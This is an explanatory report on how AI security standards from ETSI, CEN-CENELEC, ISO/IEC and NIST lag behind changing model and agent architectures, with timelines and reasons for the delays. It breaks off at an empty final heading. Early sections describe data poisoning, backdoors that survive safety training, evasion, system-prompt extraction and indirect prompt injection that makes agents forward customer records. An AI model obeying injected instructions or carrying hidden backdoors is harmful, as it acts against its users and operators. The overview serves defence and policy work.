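# Keeping AI security practice current: standards, changing architectures and the shortage of expertise

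## What is AI security, and what does a security standard do?

AI security is the protection of AI systems, including their data, models, software and connections, against people who try to steal, corrupt or misuse them. It is the branch of cybersecurity that deals with machine learning, in which a program derives its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The first attacks on a system's training examples date to 2006 and targeted software that generated signatures for computer worms, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Chatbots, image generators and AI agents have since given attackers many more targets.

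AI security concerns attacks on AI systems. Defenders' use of AI to spot intrusions in ordinary networks and criminals' use of it to prepare better attacks are separate subjects with similar names. *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow, 2023), a report for the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, makes this distinction and describes a narrow and a broad sense of AI security. In the narrow sense, AI security protects confidentiality, integrity and availability by preventing outsiders from obtaining what the owner keeps secret, altering the system or stopping others from using it. The broad sense adds qualities such as accuracy, explainability and human oversight. The two senses overlap in practice, since an operator who watches a system for ordinary errors will also notice some attacks.

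### The parts that an attacker can reach

A bank's website might offer customers an AI assistant. The assistant is built around a model trained on a very large collection of text, known as its training data. Training adjusted the model's weights, the numbers (billions in a large model) that together determine how it responds. Serving software loads the weights onto a machine, receives requests and returns answers. Each request reaches the model inside a prompt, which also contains the bank's standing instructions, known as the system prompt. The assistant may look up passages in the bank's documents and add them to the prompt. It may also have tools, other programs the model can call, for example to check a balance or send an email.

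A single organisation rarely controls all of this. Vassilev and colleagues point out that with generative AI, different organisations often collect the data, train the model, deploy it and build the application. The bank has probably never seen the training data, and the company that trained the model may not know which tools the bank has connected to it.

### The main families of attack

In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters training examples before or during training so that the finished model misbehaves. Often the attacker creates a backdoor, so the model works normally until a chosen word or pattern appears in its input. Large models learn from text and images gathered across the web, which gives attackers a way to tamper with the training data. Publishers of training datasets sometimes distribute a list of web addresses instead of the content, and an attacker may be able to buy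 a listed domain and replace what is there.

In model poisoning, the attacker changes the model itself, for instance by offering other developers a pre-trained model that contains a backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments in which such backdoors remained after developers trained the model further and after additional safety training.

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input to a trained model so that the model gets it wrong. The change is often too small for a person to notice. In the best-known demonstrations, image classifiers mistook altered stop signs for speed-limit signs.

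Extraction means obtaining information that the owner meant to keep private. An attacker who can only send queries may learn whether a particular person's record was in the training data, recover passages of that data word for word, or collect enough answers to build a working imitation of the model. Attackers can also extract system prompts. In one experiment that Vassilev and colleagues describe, a small set of fixed queries recovered more than 60% of the prompts for some combinations of model and dataset.

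Prompt injection is an attack that places instructions in text a model processes, so that the model acts against the wishes of its user or operator. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions into the system. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides them in a web page, email or document that the system later processes on somebody else's behalf. If the model has tools, the hidden instructions can make it take actions, such as forwarding a customer's records, as well as give bad answers.

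The borders between these families are not fixed. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft European standard on the cybersecurity of AI systems, extends the term "data poisoning" to data that a system retrieves while in use. A false document in the bank's files would therefore count as data poisoning under the draft, even though it was never used in training.

### Two senses of "architecture"

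Engineers use the word "architecture" for two things. Model architecture is how a model's layers of calculation fit together. Most large language models descend from the transformer, a 2017 design in which the model weighs each word of a text against the others. System architecture is how a model connects to data, memory, tools and other models. A company can replace a chatbot's model without changing the rest of the system, or connect the existing model to the company's email. Both kinds of architecture have changed considerably since 2020.

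| Date | Architecture | Change |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | System | Researchers at Facebook describe retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up documents and adds them to the model's input |
| October 2020 | Model | Google researchers apply the transformer, until then mainly a design for text, to images |
| January 2021 | Model | Google's Switch Transformer enlarges the mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each piece of input |
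| August 2022 | Model | The public release of Stable Diffusion spreads diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise step by step |
| November 2022 | System | OpenAI opens ChatGPT, a language model in the form of a chatbot, to the public |
| March 2023 | System | OpenAI announces plugins, through which ChatGPT can call outside services |
| December 2023 | Model | The Mamba design offers an alternative to the transformer: it keeps a running summary of a text and does not compare all its words with one another |
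| October 2024 | System | Anthropic releases a test version of "computer use", with which its model Claude operates a desktop by clicking and typing |
| November 2024 | System | Anthropic publishes the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to tools and data |
| June 2025 | System | Anthropic describes a research assistant in which one agent directs several others working in parallel |

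An agent, in this sense, is a system in which a model chooses and carries out actions through tools over many steps. The result of each action goes back into the model's input, so any web page or file the agent opens could carry an attack. Risk also passes between the two architectures. A weakness in a widely used model can affect every application that other companies have built on it, and an application can expose a model to dangers it did not face on its own, such as indirect prompt injection through a customer's email.

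### Why ordinary software security is not enough

Much of ordinary software security still applies to AI systems, which stolen passwords and unpatched servers endanger as they would any other program. Bezombes and colleagues argued in 2023 that AI is in essence software, so organisations could apply existing security standards to it with some guidance. They also said that those standards did not seem to cover tracing data and components back to their origin or measuring robustness, and that parts of the subject were still being researched. The CEN-CENELEC draft similarly treats conventional cybersecurity as necessary, but covers only weaknesses specific to AI.

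AI security differs most from ordinary software security in how flaws are repaired. When somebody reports a flaw in ordinary software, a programmer can usually find the faulty lines, rewrite them and send out a patch. A trained model has no such lines, because its behaviour comes from all its weights together, and engineers can rarely trace a particular failure to a few of them. They can retrain the model, which is expensive, or train it a little further, which may not remove the flaw. They can also put filters and restrictions around the model, but the flaw remains. Under ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, developers must supply security updates "where possible" and must have contingency plans for systems that cannot receive them. They should also treat a major update as a new version and repeat the security testing, because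 a change meant to fix one behaviour may alter others.

It is also harder to know whether an AI defence works. Cryptographers can often prove that a scheme is secure under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues observe that no comparable proofs exist for widely used machine-learning methods, so developers adopt many defences because they appear to work, and a new attack may defeat them.

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending their own commands to the database separately from the user's text. A language model, however, receives instructions and data through the same channel, and developers have no equally reliable way to keep them apart.

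### From law to community list

A standard turns a general duty into requirements that somebody can check. The EU has the most elaborate arrangement, with a law, the AI Act adopted in 2024, at the top. Article 15(5) requires high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants, to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. The Act largely leaves open how to meet this requirement.

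Harmonised standards supply the method. Under the procedure described in the European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards, the Commission sends a request to the recognised European standards bodies, CEN (the European Committee for Standardization), its electrotechnical counterpart CENELEC, and ETSI (the European Telecommunications Standards Institute), whose experts write the standard. The Commission then checks the standard against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Once it is cited, authorities presume that a provider who follows the standard complies with the parts of the law it covers, unless they can prove otherwise. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Commission announced the citation of one such standard, EN 18286 on quality management. A draft, such as the one on cybersecurity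 that CEN and CENELEC circulated for comment in May 2026, does not carry this presumption.

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to develop standards for the AI Act through their joint committee on AI, JTC 21. In slides on the committee's work, Hallensleben (2025) counted about 200 experts from some 25 countries in the committee and more than 1,000 in the national groups that support it. One of the committee's five working groups works on cybersecurity with ETSI and ENISA.

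National standards bodies have to adopt a European standard even if it is not cited in the Official Journal, and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. But following an uncited standard does not create a presumption of compliance with a law. ETSI's standard has thirteen principles, which cover a system from design to disposal. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Some requirements are easy to check. For example, developers must publish a cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, for each model component they release, so that recipients can tell whether anyone has altered it. Others depend heavily on the assessor's judgement. Systems must withstand adversarial attacks, for instance, but the standard sets no threshold for how many or how strong. The benefit to an organisation is mainly commercial, since companies that follow the standard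 should make sure that their outside suppliers do too.

ETSI first issued this document as a technical specification, a lighter form that a technical committee can publish without a vote of the national bodies. Technical reports carry even less weight. StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* describes one that CEN and CENELEC are preparing to explain how the AI Act's standards fit together. That report will contain no requirements, and nobody will be able to claim compliance with the law by following it.

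The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write standards for use worldwide, and CEN and CENELEC can adopt these as European standards. ISO/IEC 27001 contains requirements for managing information security. An organisation can hire an outside auditor to certify that it meets them, and can show the certificate to customers. Not every standard can be used this way. ISS's *ISO/IEC 27090:2026* (2026), the Serbian standards institute's record of ISO/IEC 27090, describes that standard as a source of information on threats to AI systems and on how to detect and mitigate them. IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27090* (2026), a consultancy's summary, mentions about a page of advice on each of at least a dozen threats. An organisation may learn a good deal from this advice, but an auditor cannot certify an organisation against it.

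NIST, a US government agency, publishes voluntary guidance on AI security. Vassilev and colleagues' catalogue of attacks, for example, is meant to give other authors a common vocabulary. NIST is also preparing overlays, described in its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025). An overlay selects measures from an existing catalogue and adapts them to one kind of system. The AI overlays draw on the catalogue that US federal agencies already use, so an organisation that knows it can extend its present practice to AI.

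Community lists have the least formal standing. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation whose volunteers maintain the AI Exchange, a collection of threats and remedies. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation in the United States, runs ATLAS, a public database of techniques that attackers have used or demonstrated against AI systems. Neither list gives users a certificate or legal protection. Practitioners and standards writers use them because they are free and specific. ETSI, for example, lists the AI Exchange as a reference under ten of its thirteen principles and ATLAS under five.

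### The people who do the work

AI security depends on several occupations. Security staff control access to an organisation's systems, watch for intrusions and respond to incidents. Machine-learning engineers prepare data, train or adapt models and connect them to applications. Auditors, who work for the organisation itself or for an outside assessment body, check whether a system or organisation meets a set of requirements.

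These groups do not always use the same words. Specialists in attacks on machine learning tend to use "privacy attack" for what security staff call a breach of confidentiality, even when the attacker steals a model and no personal data is involved. Vassilev and colleagues cite such differences as a reason for their catalogue.

Standards usually assign duties to organisations and give less detail about who should carry them out. ETSI divides most of the duties among developers, system operators and data custodians, and one company may hold all three roles. It requires security training that fits each employee's role and recommends independent testers with technical skills relevant to the AI system. Bezombes and colleagues surveyed the field in 2023 and found no standards for the competences or tools of auditors who would assess whether AI systems comply with the law.

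## How far behind the technology are AI security standards?

Security agencies published international guidelines on securing AI systems in November 2023, a year after OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public. In December 2025, ETSI adopted a European standard developed from those guidelines. In October 2026, the standard meant to help companies meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement was still a draft, and NIST's project page listed no draft of its planned measures for AI agents.

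### ETSI: from guidelines to a European standard

ETSI's standard, EN 304 223, took 25 months to develop from guidelines that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the American agency CISA wrote together. Cyber agencies in other countries endorsed the guidelines, and the UK government based a voluntary code of practice on them, which it published in January 2025. ETSI issued a technical specification in April 2025 and adopted the European standard on 8 December 2025.

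The longest stage was the 14 months between the guidelines and the UK code. ETSI's part took eight months, including an approval procedure that ran from 8 September to 8 December. The text gained a higher formal status in that time but apparently changed little. Hall wrote in *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI*, a post from the UK's technology ministry, that organisations familiar with the specification would recognise its principles in the standard. National standards bodies then had until 30 September 2026, almost three years after the guidelines, to publish the standard and withdraw any conflicting standards of their own.

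The contents of ETSI's standard are older than its adoption date suggests. Its reference list includes no dated work later than 2024 and cites the 2023 edition of NIST's catalogue of attacks, although the 2025 edition had already come out. The standard defines "prompt" and "system prompt" but has no entry for agents or tools. Parts of it are still relevant to newer systems. Its introduction mentions indirect prompt injection, and one provision limits an AI system's permissions on other systems to those it needs, which would apply to an agent with access to a company's email.

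### The AI Act: postponed rules and one cited standard

In May 2023, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk AI systems by April 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, records that they missed this deadline. The Commission revised its request in June 2025 and extended the deadline to August, which they also missed. The second deadline was never realistic on the committee's own schedule. In May 2025, Hallensleben expected public comment on most drafts to start in the third quarter and work on the comments to continue into early 2026.

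The delay mattered because the law's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. A company selling software that ranks job applicants would have had to meet them without a harmonised standard, and so without a presumption of compliance. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules would have begun to apply.

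The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says that complying with the AI Act became more burdensome than expected because of "the delayed preparation of standards" and because member states were slow to set up national authorities and assessment arrangements. Rules for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Rules for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover now apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

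The Commission wanted to tie the start of the rules to the readiness of the standards and other support. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a guide by the law firm A&O Shearman. If the standards are late again, the rules will apply without them unless legislators amend the Act a second time.

The Commission has so far cited one harmonised standard for the AI Act, EN 18286 on quality management. CEN and CENELEC sent it out for comment on 30 October 2025, seven weeks late. CEN-CENELEC's *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025) then gave a planned publication date of 31 January 2027, but the later stages went much faster than that. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its citation to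 14 October, 41 months after the Commission's request.

EN 18286 covers how a provider organises its work, from design to incident reporting, but does not specify how a system should resist an attack. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up the most delayed of the other drafts, with a target of the last quarter of 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). On 21 October 2026, the European Parliament's researchers still described all of the remaining standards as under development.

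The Commission has not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models, the large models that chatbots and most agents use. It refers their developers to a code of practice, but following the code does not give them a presumption of compliance.

### The cybersecurity draft and ISO/IEC 27090

The draft on security itself is CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), usually known as prEN 18282. Work on it started about a year and a half after the Commission's request. The German standards institute, DIN, has two records of the project with different start dates. DIN's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026) gives 5 November 2024, and the other record gives 2 October.

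CEN and CENELEC sent the draft out for comment on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after the planned date of 27 August 2025. A 12-week ballot of national standards bodies began that day, and the German public could comment until 15 July. At that point, publication was planned for 12 January 2027. There is no public record of a later stage, so the drafters appear to be still working through the comments.

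EN 18286 took eleven and a half months to go from the start of public comment to citation. As a rough estimate, the same pace would have the Commission citing prEN 18282, the draft cybersecurity standard, in late April 2027, about seven months before the first high-risk rules apply. prEN 18282 may well be harder to agree on, since it has to define how much resistance to attack is enough.

The draft also seems to have been written mainly with non-generative systems in mind. According to its table of contents, measures against data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws take up about eleven pages, while threats related to generative models, including large language models, take up about one.

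The international document, ISO/IEC 27090, took longer still. According to IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27090*, the committee began work in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. It circulated a draft, ISO/IEC's *Guidance for addressing security threats to artificial intelligence systems* (2025), for comment until 9 July 2025. The text reached the final-draft stage in March 2026, and the finished document, ISO/IEC's *Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems* (2026), came out on 14 October 2026. That was between 46 and 57 months after work began, depending on which month in 2022 it started.

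Work on ISO/IEC 27090 began in 2022, but the drafters probably added some of the material as they went along. IsecT lists prompt injection among the threats the standard covers, and that term came into use only in September 2022. A long drafting period can leave a standard out of date, but it also gives the committee time to cover new attacks, at least until the final stages.

### NIST: one outline in fourteen months

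NIST announced its overlays with a concept paper on 14 August 2025. Participants in a workshop on the Cyber AI Profile, a related NIST project, had asked for guidelines on putting security measures into practice, according to NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*. The paper proposed five overlays, covering generative AI (such as chatbots), predictive AI, single agents, systems of several agents, and AI developers.

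On 8 January 2026 NIST published an annotated outline of one of these, on using and adapting predictive AI. Predictive models classify or forecast, as when a bank estimates whether a payment is fraudulent, and organisations were using them long before chatbots. NIST asked for comments by 13 February to consider for a first public draft. The project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* (2025), was last updated on 20 October 2026 and listed neither that draft nor an outline for either kind of agent system.

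The October update changed the project's name from COSAiS to COSIS, because an executive order of 29 September 2026 requires federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". NIST left its earlier documents unaltered, so anyone looking for the project's work has to search under both names.

The table gives the main intervals in whole months.

| Document | From | To | Months |
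|---|---|---|---|
| EN 304 223 | International guidelines, November 2023 | UK code of practice, January 2025 | 14 |
| EN 304 223 | Technical specification, April 2025 | Adoption, December 2025 | 8 |
| EN 304 223 | International guidelines, November 2023 | Adoption, December 2025 | 25 |
| AI Act standards | Commission's request, May 2023 | First citation (EN 18286), October 2026 | 41 |
| prEN 18282 | Start of work, November 2024 | Draft sent for comment, May 2026 | 18 |
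| prEN 18282 | Start of work, November 2024 | Planned publication, January 2027 | 26 |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Start of work, 2022 | Publication, October 2026 | 46–57 |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Draft sent for comment, April 2025 | Publication, October 2026 | 18 |
| NIST overlays | Concept paper, August 2025 | Outline for predictive AI, January 2026 | 5 |
| NIST overlays | Concept paper, August 2025 | No draft for agents listed, October 2026 | 14 |

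### What changed while the committees were drafting

The first version of the specification for Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools and data, is dated 5 November 2024. According to one of DIN's records, work on the European draft, prEN 18282, began the same day.

The protocol's maintainers had issued three revisions by the end of November 2025. The first, dated 26 March, added a framework for authorisation, the process by which a user lets a program act on an account. The second, dated 18 June, tightened that framework, partly to stop a malicious server from obtaining the digital keys to other services. The third, dated 25 November, added experimental support for long-running tasks. All three came out before CEN and CENELEC had sent their cybersecurity draft out for comment.

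This comparison is somewhat unfair to the committees, because a protocol's maintainers have only one piece of technology to describe and can change its specification without a ballot in more than thirty countries. The June and March revisions also show that developers were already writing security rules for agents' connections while the committees were still preparing formal standards, but following those rules did not give a company any presumption of compliance.

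Agents also became able to complete much longer tasks. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, measures this with a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

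The number of doublings in a drafting period is the period's length divided by the doubling time. An increase from one hour to 27 hours is about 4.8 doublings. Over the 20 months from March 2025 to November 2026, that is one doubling every 4.2 months, somewhat slower than METR's own estimate. The two end points are not strictly comparable, because METR obtained the 27-hour figure on a newer and harder set of tasks. In March 2025, METR estimated that the doubling time since 2019 had been about seven months.

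A full drafting cycle in Europe takes six years on average, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), and the Commission wants to cut that to four. The next table shows the number of doublings at each of the three rates.

| Drafting period | Months | Every 7 months | Every 4.2 months | Every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
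| EN 304 223, specification to adoption | 8 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| prEN 18282, start to planned publication | 26 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 7.2 |
| Commission's target for an average standard | 48 | 6.9 | 11.4 | 13.3 |
| Average European standard at present | 72 | 10.3 | 17.1 | 20.0 |

Between the start of work on prEN 18282 and its publication, time horizons would grow about 13-fold at the slowest rate and about 150-fold at the fastest. The true figure probably lies between the two, because drafting began before the recent acceleration. The eight-month delay in sending the draft out for comment was alone long enough for time horizons to double about twice at the recent rates.

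The figures for the longer periods are much less reliable. Twenty doublings would turn one hour into more than a million hours, or several centuries of full-time work by one person. Nobody has measured anything close to that, and a trend observed over a few years cannot support such a forecast. The calculation still shows that a six-year drafting cycle is very long compared with any of the doubling times METR has found.

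### Capability is not architecture

A security standard does not become obsolete just because models' time horizon has doubled seven times. METR's measure describes what models can accomplish, mostly in software work, and developers can raise it through better training without changing the architecture. An instruction to limit an agent's permissions applies to a 27-hour task as much as to a one-hour task.

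Security risk can also rise without any increase in a model's capability. A company that connects an existing chatbot to its customers' email exposes the chatbot to indirect prompt injection, but the model is no more capable than before, so a measure of capability does not reflect the added risk.

Capability still has some effect on security, because an agent that completes longer tasks will generally read more outside material and take more actions before anyone checks the result. An attacker then has more places to hide an instruction, and a successful attack may do more damage before somebody notices it. METR's figures are a reason to review security measures often, but a committee cannot use them to identify which clauses have stopped working.

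A more direct measure is the time between when an architecture appears and when a standard covers it. Researchers described retrieval-augmented generation in May 2020, and prEN 18282, which counts tampering with retrieved documents as data poisoning, went out for comment six years later. But few companies used retrieval with language models in 2020, and such systems spread after ChatGPT was released. Counted from that release, the interval is 42 months. For tools, OpenAI announced ChatGPT's plugins in March 2023, and NIST proposed overlays for agents 29 months later. Forty-three months after the plugin announcement, NIST had still not listed a draft of the overlays.

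Even with a fixed starting point, the lag depends on which document one counts. The international guidelines came out 12 months after the release of ChatGPT, the UK code after 26 months, ETSI's specification after 29 and its European standard after 37. ISO/IEC 27090 came out after 47 months, and prEN 18282 will follow after 50 if CEN and CENELEC keep to their January 2027 date. Security teams could therefore get advice within a year, but a provider that needs a cybersecurity standard with legal effect under the AI Act will have waited at least four years, and must then wait for the Commission to cite it.

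## Why do the standards take so long, and what makes them faster?

If a committee follows the timings CEN and CENELEC recommend, a harmonised standard takes a little under two years from proposal to adoption. EN 18286, the first for the AI Act, took more than three years from the Commission's request, and the cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, is still unfinished. Voting rules explain only a small part of the difference.

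### The stages of a European standard

The Commission's request starts the procedure. The joint committee, JTC 21, proposes a project. The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC approve it, and a working group of experts writes a draft. CENELEC's *Drafting of European Standards up to Enquiry stage* requires the committee's secretary to circulate at least one working version to members, who have between four weeks and three months to comment.

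The finished draft goes to Enquiry, a public consultation combined with a vote of the national standards bodies. CEN-CENELEC's *European Standards* explains that, depending on the result, the committee either publishes the text or revises it and submits it to a second ballot, the Formal Vote. A successful text is ratified exactly five weeks later, according to CENELEC's *Finalization and implementation of European Standards*. Finally, the Commission assesses the standard and decides whether to cite it in the Official Journal.

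The table gives the shortest normal time for each stage under the rules that CEN and CENELEC began to introduce in the last quarter of 2026.

| Stage | Weeks | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Vote to start the project | 4 | Rule (8 weeks for joint committees until 2026) |
| Drafting | 50 | Recommended minimum |
| National bodies prepare their consultations | 4 | Rule |
| Enquiry | 12 | Rule |
| Handling of comments | 18 | Recommendation |
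| Formal Vote | 4 | Rule |
| Ratification | 5 | Rule |
| Total to adoption | 97 | |
| Commission's assessment and citation | 13 | Time taken for EN 18286; no fixed minimum |

Drafting takes up about half of the 97 weeks. CENELEC's *Drafting homegrown European Standards for citation in the Official Journal* recommends this much time because the drafters of a harmonised standard must check it against the law before the Enquiry. CEN's *Drafting of European Standards up to Enquiry stage* allows committees that fall behind to change their target dates once or ask for a tolerance of 39 weeks. prEN 18282 went to Enquiry 36 weeks after its planned date, a delay within that tolerance.

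ISO and IEC use similar stages. Their directives allow 12 weeks to vote on a proposal, at least eight to comment on a committee draft, 12 to vote on a draft standard and eight to vote on the final text. These periods add up to 40 weeks, or about nine months. ISO/IEC 27090 took at least 46 months, so voting and comment took up at most about a fifth of that time.

### The pacing problem

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, gave the general explanation in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), a book he edited with Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert. He argued that technologies develop at an accelerating rate while legislatures, regulators and courts work no faster than before, and in some cases more slowly. He called this the pacing problem. Legislators also tend to write rules for a technology as it exists at the time, so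 a rule can be out of date even if they finish it on schedule. Marchant's remedies included rules with expiry dates, compulsory periodic reviews and "soft law", such as codes and standards that organisations follow without a legal obligation.

In *Standards for AI Governance* (2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, Peter Cihon argued that international standards could spread good practice across borders without a treaty, because companies adopt them to win customers and trade rules encourage governments to use them. He also saw that the standards bodies lacked AI expertise, and he urged AI laboratories to learn how standards committees work, take part in them, and develop their own standards in parallel that the committees could adopt later.

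Marchant's account alone does not explain why one standard takes 21 months and another 37. Comparison with a second EU law helps separate the effects of the procedure from those of AI.

### Is AI unusually slow?

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products with digital elements, such as routers, smart door locks, operating systems and password managers. It uses harmonised standards in the same way as the AI Act, and CEN and CENELEC write many of them under the same rules. The first came out on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. Its main part, EN 40000-1-2, sets out general principles for managing a product's security from design to disposal.

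The next table compares it with EN 18286 in whole months. The count for EN 18286 ends on 12 July 2026, when CEN and CENELEC adopted that standard, and the other count ends with the November publication.

| Interval | AI Act, EN 18286 | Cyber Resilience Act, EN 40000-1-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's request to Enquiry | 29 | 8 |
| Enquiry to adoption or publication | 8 | 13 |
| Request to adoption or publication | 37 | 21 |
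| Law's entry into force to adoption or publication | 23 | 23 |

The AI standard took almost twice as long as the Cyber Resilience Act standard if measured from the Commission's request, but the same time if measured from the day each law came into force. The Commission requested the AI standards in May 2023, while Parliament and the Council were still negotiating the AI Act and over a year before it came into force in August 2024. It requested the Cyber Resilience Act standards in February 2025, two months after that law came into force. Part of the AI standards' apparent delay therefore comes from the Commission requesting them before the law was finished.

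EN 18286 also moved faster once it reached Enquiry, so the delay was in the drafting. The same is true of prEN 18282, and an early start does not explain that delay, because work on it began after the AI Act was in force. Drafting took about 83 weeks from the earlier of the two start dates in DIN's records, or about 78 from the later one, well over the recommended 50. By comparison, EN 40000-1-2 took 31 weeks to draft, from its start on 5 March 2025 (DIN, *Cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements*, 2025) to its Enquiry on 9 October (iTeh Standards, *Cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements*, 2025).

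This is the best evidence that AI security is harder to standardise than ordinary product security, but the two documents are not equivalent. EN 40000-1-2 contains principles and leaves the details to later standards for particular products. More than 30 standards for the Cyber Resilience Act are in preparation, and those with detailed requirements may take much longer. EN 40000-1-2 also had more earlier work to build on than prEN 18282. Its committee had already written security standards for radio equipment, and IBF Solutions, a product compliance company, describes the new series as an expansion of earlier approaches.

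### No agreed test of resistance to attack

CENELEC's guidance requires drafters of harmonised standards to make every requirement objectively verifiable, and it forbids phrases such as "sufficiently strong". The European Commission applies similar criteria. In its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, it describes a checklist under which tests should be reproducible and a standard's wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices.

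An assessor can often check whether a connected door lock or a router encrypts its traffic or accepts a default password, and a second assessor will get the same answer. Nobody has an equivalent test for a model's resistance to attack. A laboratory can run a thousand known attacks and count the failures, but the result mostly describes those attacks, and an attacker who knows the defence will try something else. A drafter who writes "the system shall block 95% of prompt injections" must also say which injections, who chooses them and how often the list changes.

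ETSI avoided this difficulty by setting no threshold for resistance to attack, which is acceptable in a baseline that gives no presumption of compliance with the AI Act. CEN and CENELEC cannot do the same in prEN 18282 if they want the Commission to cite it. The order in which the documents appeared is consistent with this explanation, because the first AI Act standard to be finished covers how a company organises its work, which an auditor can check by reading records and interviewing staff.

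The Commission reviewed every draft standard for the AI Act in February 2025 and found a related weakness in the level of detail of the technical requirements. The other main problems were the standards' structure, their scope and how they fitted together, and better attack tests would not have solved those.

Missing tests probably explain much of the trouble with prEN 18282, but they cannot explain slow AI standards in general. ISO/IEC 27090 took about four years even though it offers guidance and so needed no verifiable thresholds.

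### Experts and their employers

JTC 21 had about 200 experts in 2025. Interest in the committee had brought in many people "who are new to standards drafting", which a presentation on its work for the Council of the EU listed as a difficulty, alongside technical complexity and the time needed for consensus. A specialist in machine learning may know a great deal about evasion attacks but have no experience of writing a clause that an auditor can apply. Bringing AI specialists into the committees, as Cihon advises, therefore slows the work, at least at first.

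The people who know most about advanced AI systems tend to work for the companies that the standards will bind. When the Commission rejected a proposal to copy the conflict-of-interest rules that apply to its own expert groups, it argued that such rules would exclude AI providers and deprive the work of "much needed technical industry expertise".

Sources disagree about how many of the experts come from industry. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, reported in January 2025 that 55% of the committee's 143 members worked for companies or consultancies. A task group inside JTC 21 surveyed members in March 2025. According to the Commission, the answers show that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts.

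Both figures may be fair counts of different things. A questionnaire includes only the people who answer it, and a self-employed consultant could be counted as "independent" in one figure and as an industry representative in the other. Outsiders cannot check this, because the committee's online platform lists only the national body that appointed each expert, and a code of conduct forbids participants from revealing one another's affiliations without consent.

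Slow work also affects who takes part, because a large company can pay someone to attend meetings for three years more easily than a charity can. The EU pays four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions in standardisation. Their annual grants cover all subjects, not only AI, and average €1.37 million for the consumer body and €366,000 for the trade unions' confederation. These organisations have influence. The small-business body leads the working group that wrote EN 18286, and the trade unions lead the task group on inclusiveness. Even so, the Commission lists the length of the procedures and the cost of taking part among their main difficulties.

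### The Commission's own part

Some of the delay came from decisions about the law. JTC 21 could have saved time by adopting ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI in an organisation. The Commission concluded that it did not fit the AI Act's requirement for a quality management system, because it used a different concept of risk and its management system had a different objective. The committee therefore had to write EN 18286 itself. The Commission had a legal reason to reject ISO/IEC 42001, since citing a standard with the wrong aim would have given companies a presumption of compliance for work that did not meet the Act's requirement.

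The Commission also reviewed the drafts late. Its full review came 21 months after its request, when the original deadline was two months away. About a dozen officials did the review. Seven Commission officials were registered as observers in JTC 21, though two were less active. The observers could explain the law but took no part in the drafting. Both staff numbers are small for a set of standards that ranges from data quality to cybersecurity.

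If standards are late or inadequate, Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself, and systems that follow them are also presumed to comply. During the Ombudsman's inquiry, the Commission said that it was not planning any and preferred standards that reflect the state of the art and a consensus of industry and society. Common specifications might arrive sooner, but officials would still have to define how much resistance to attack is enough, with fewer experts to help them.

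### The exceptional measures of October 2025

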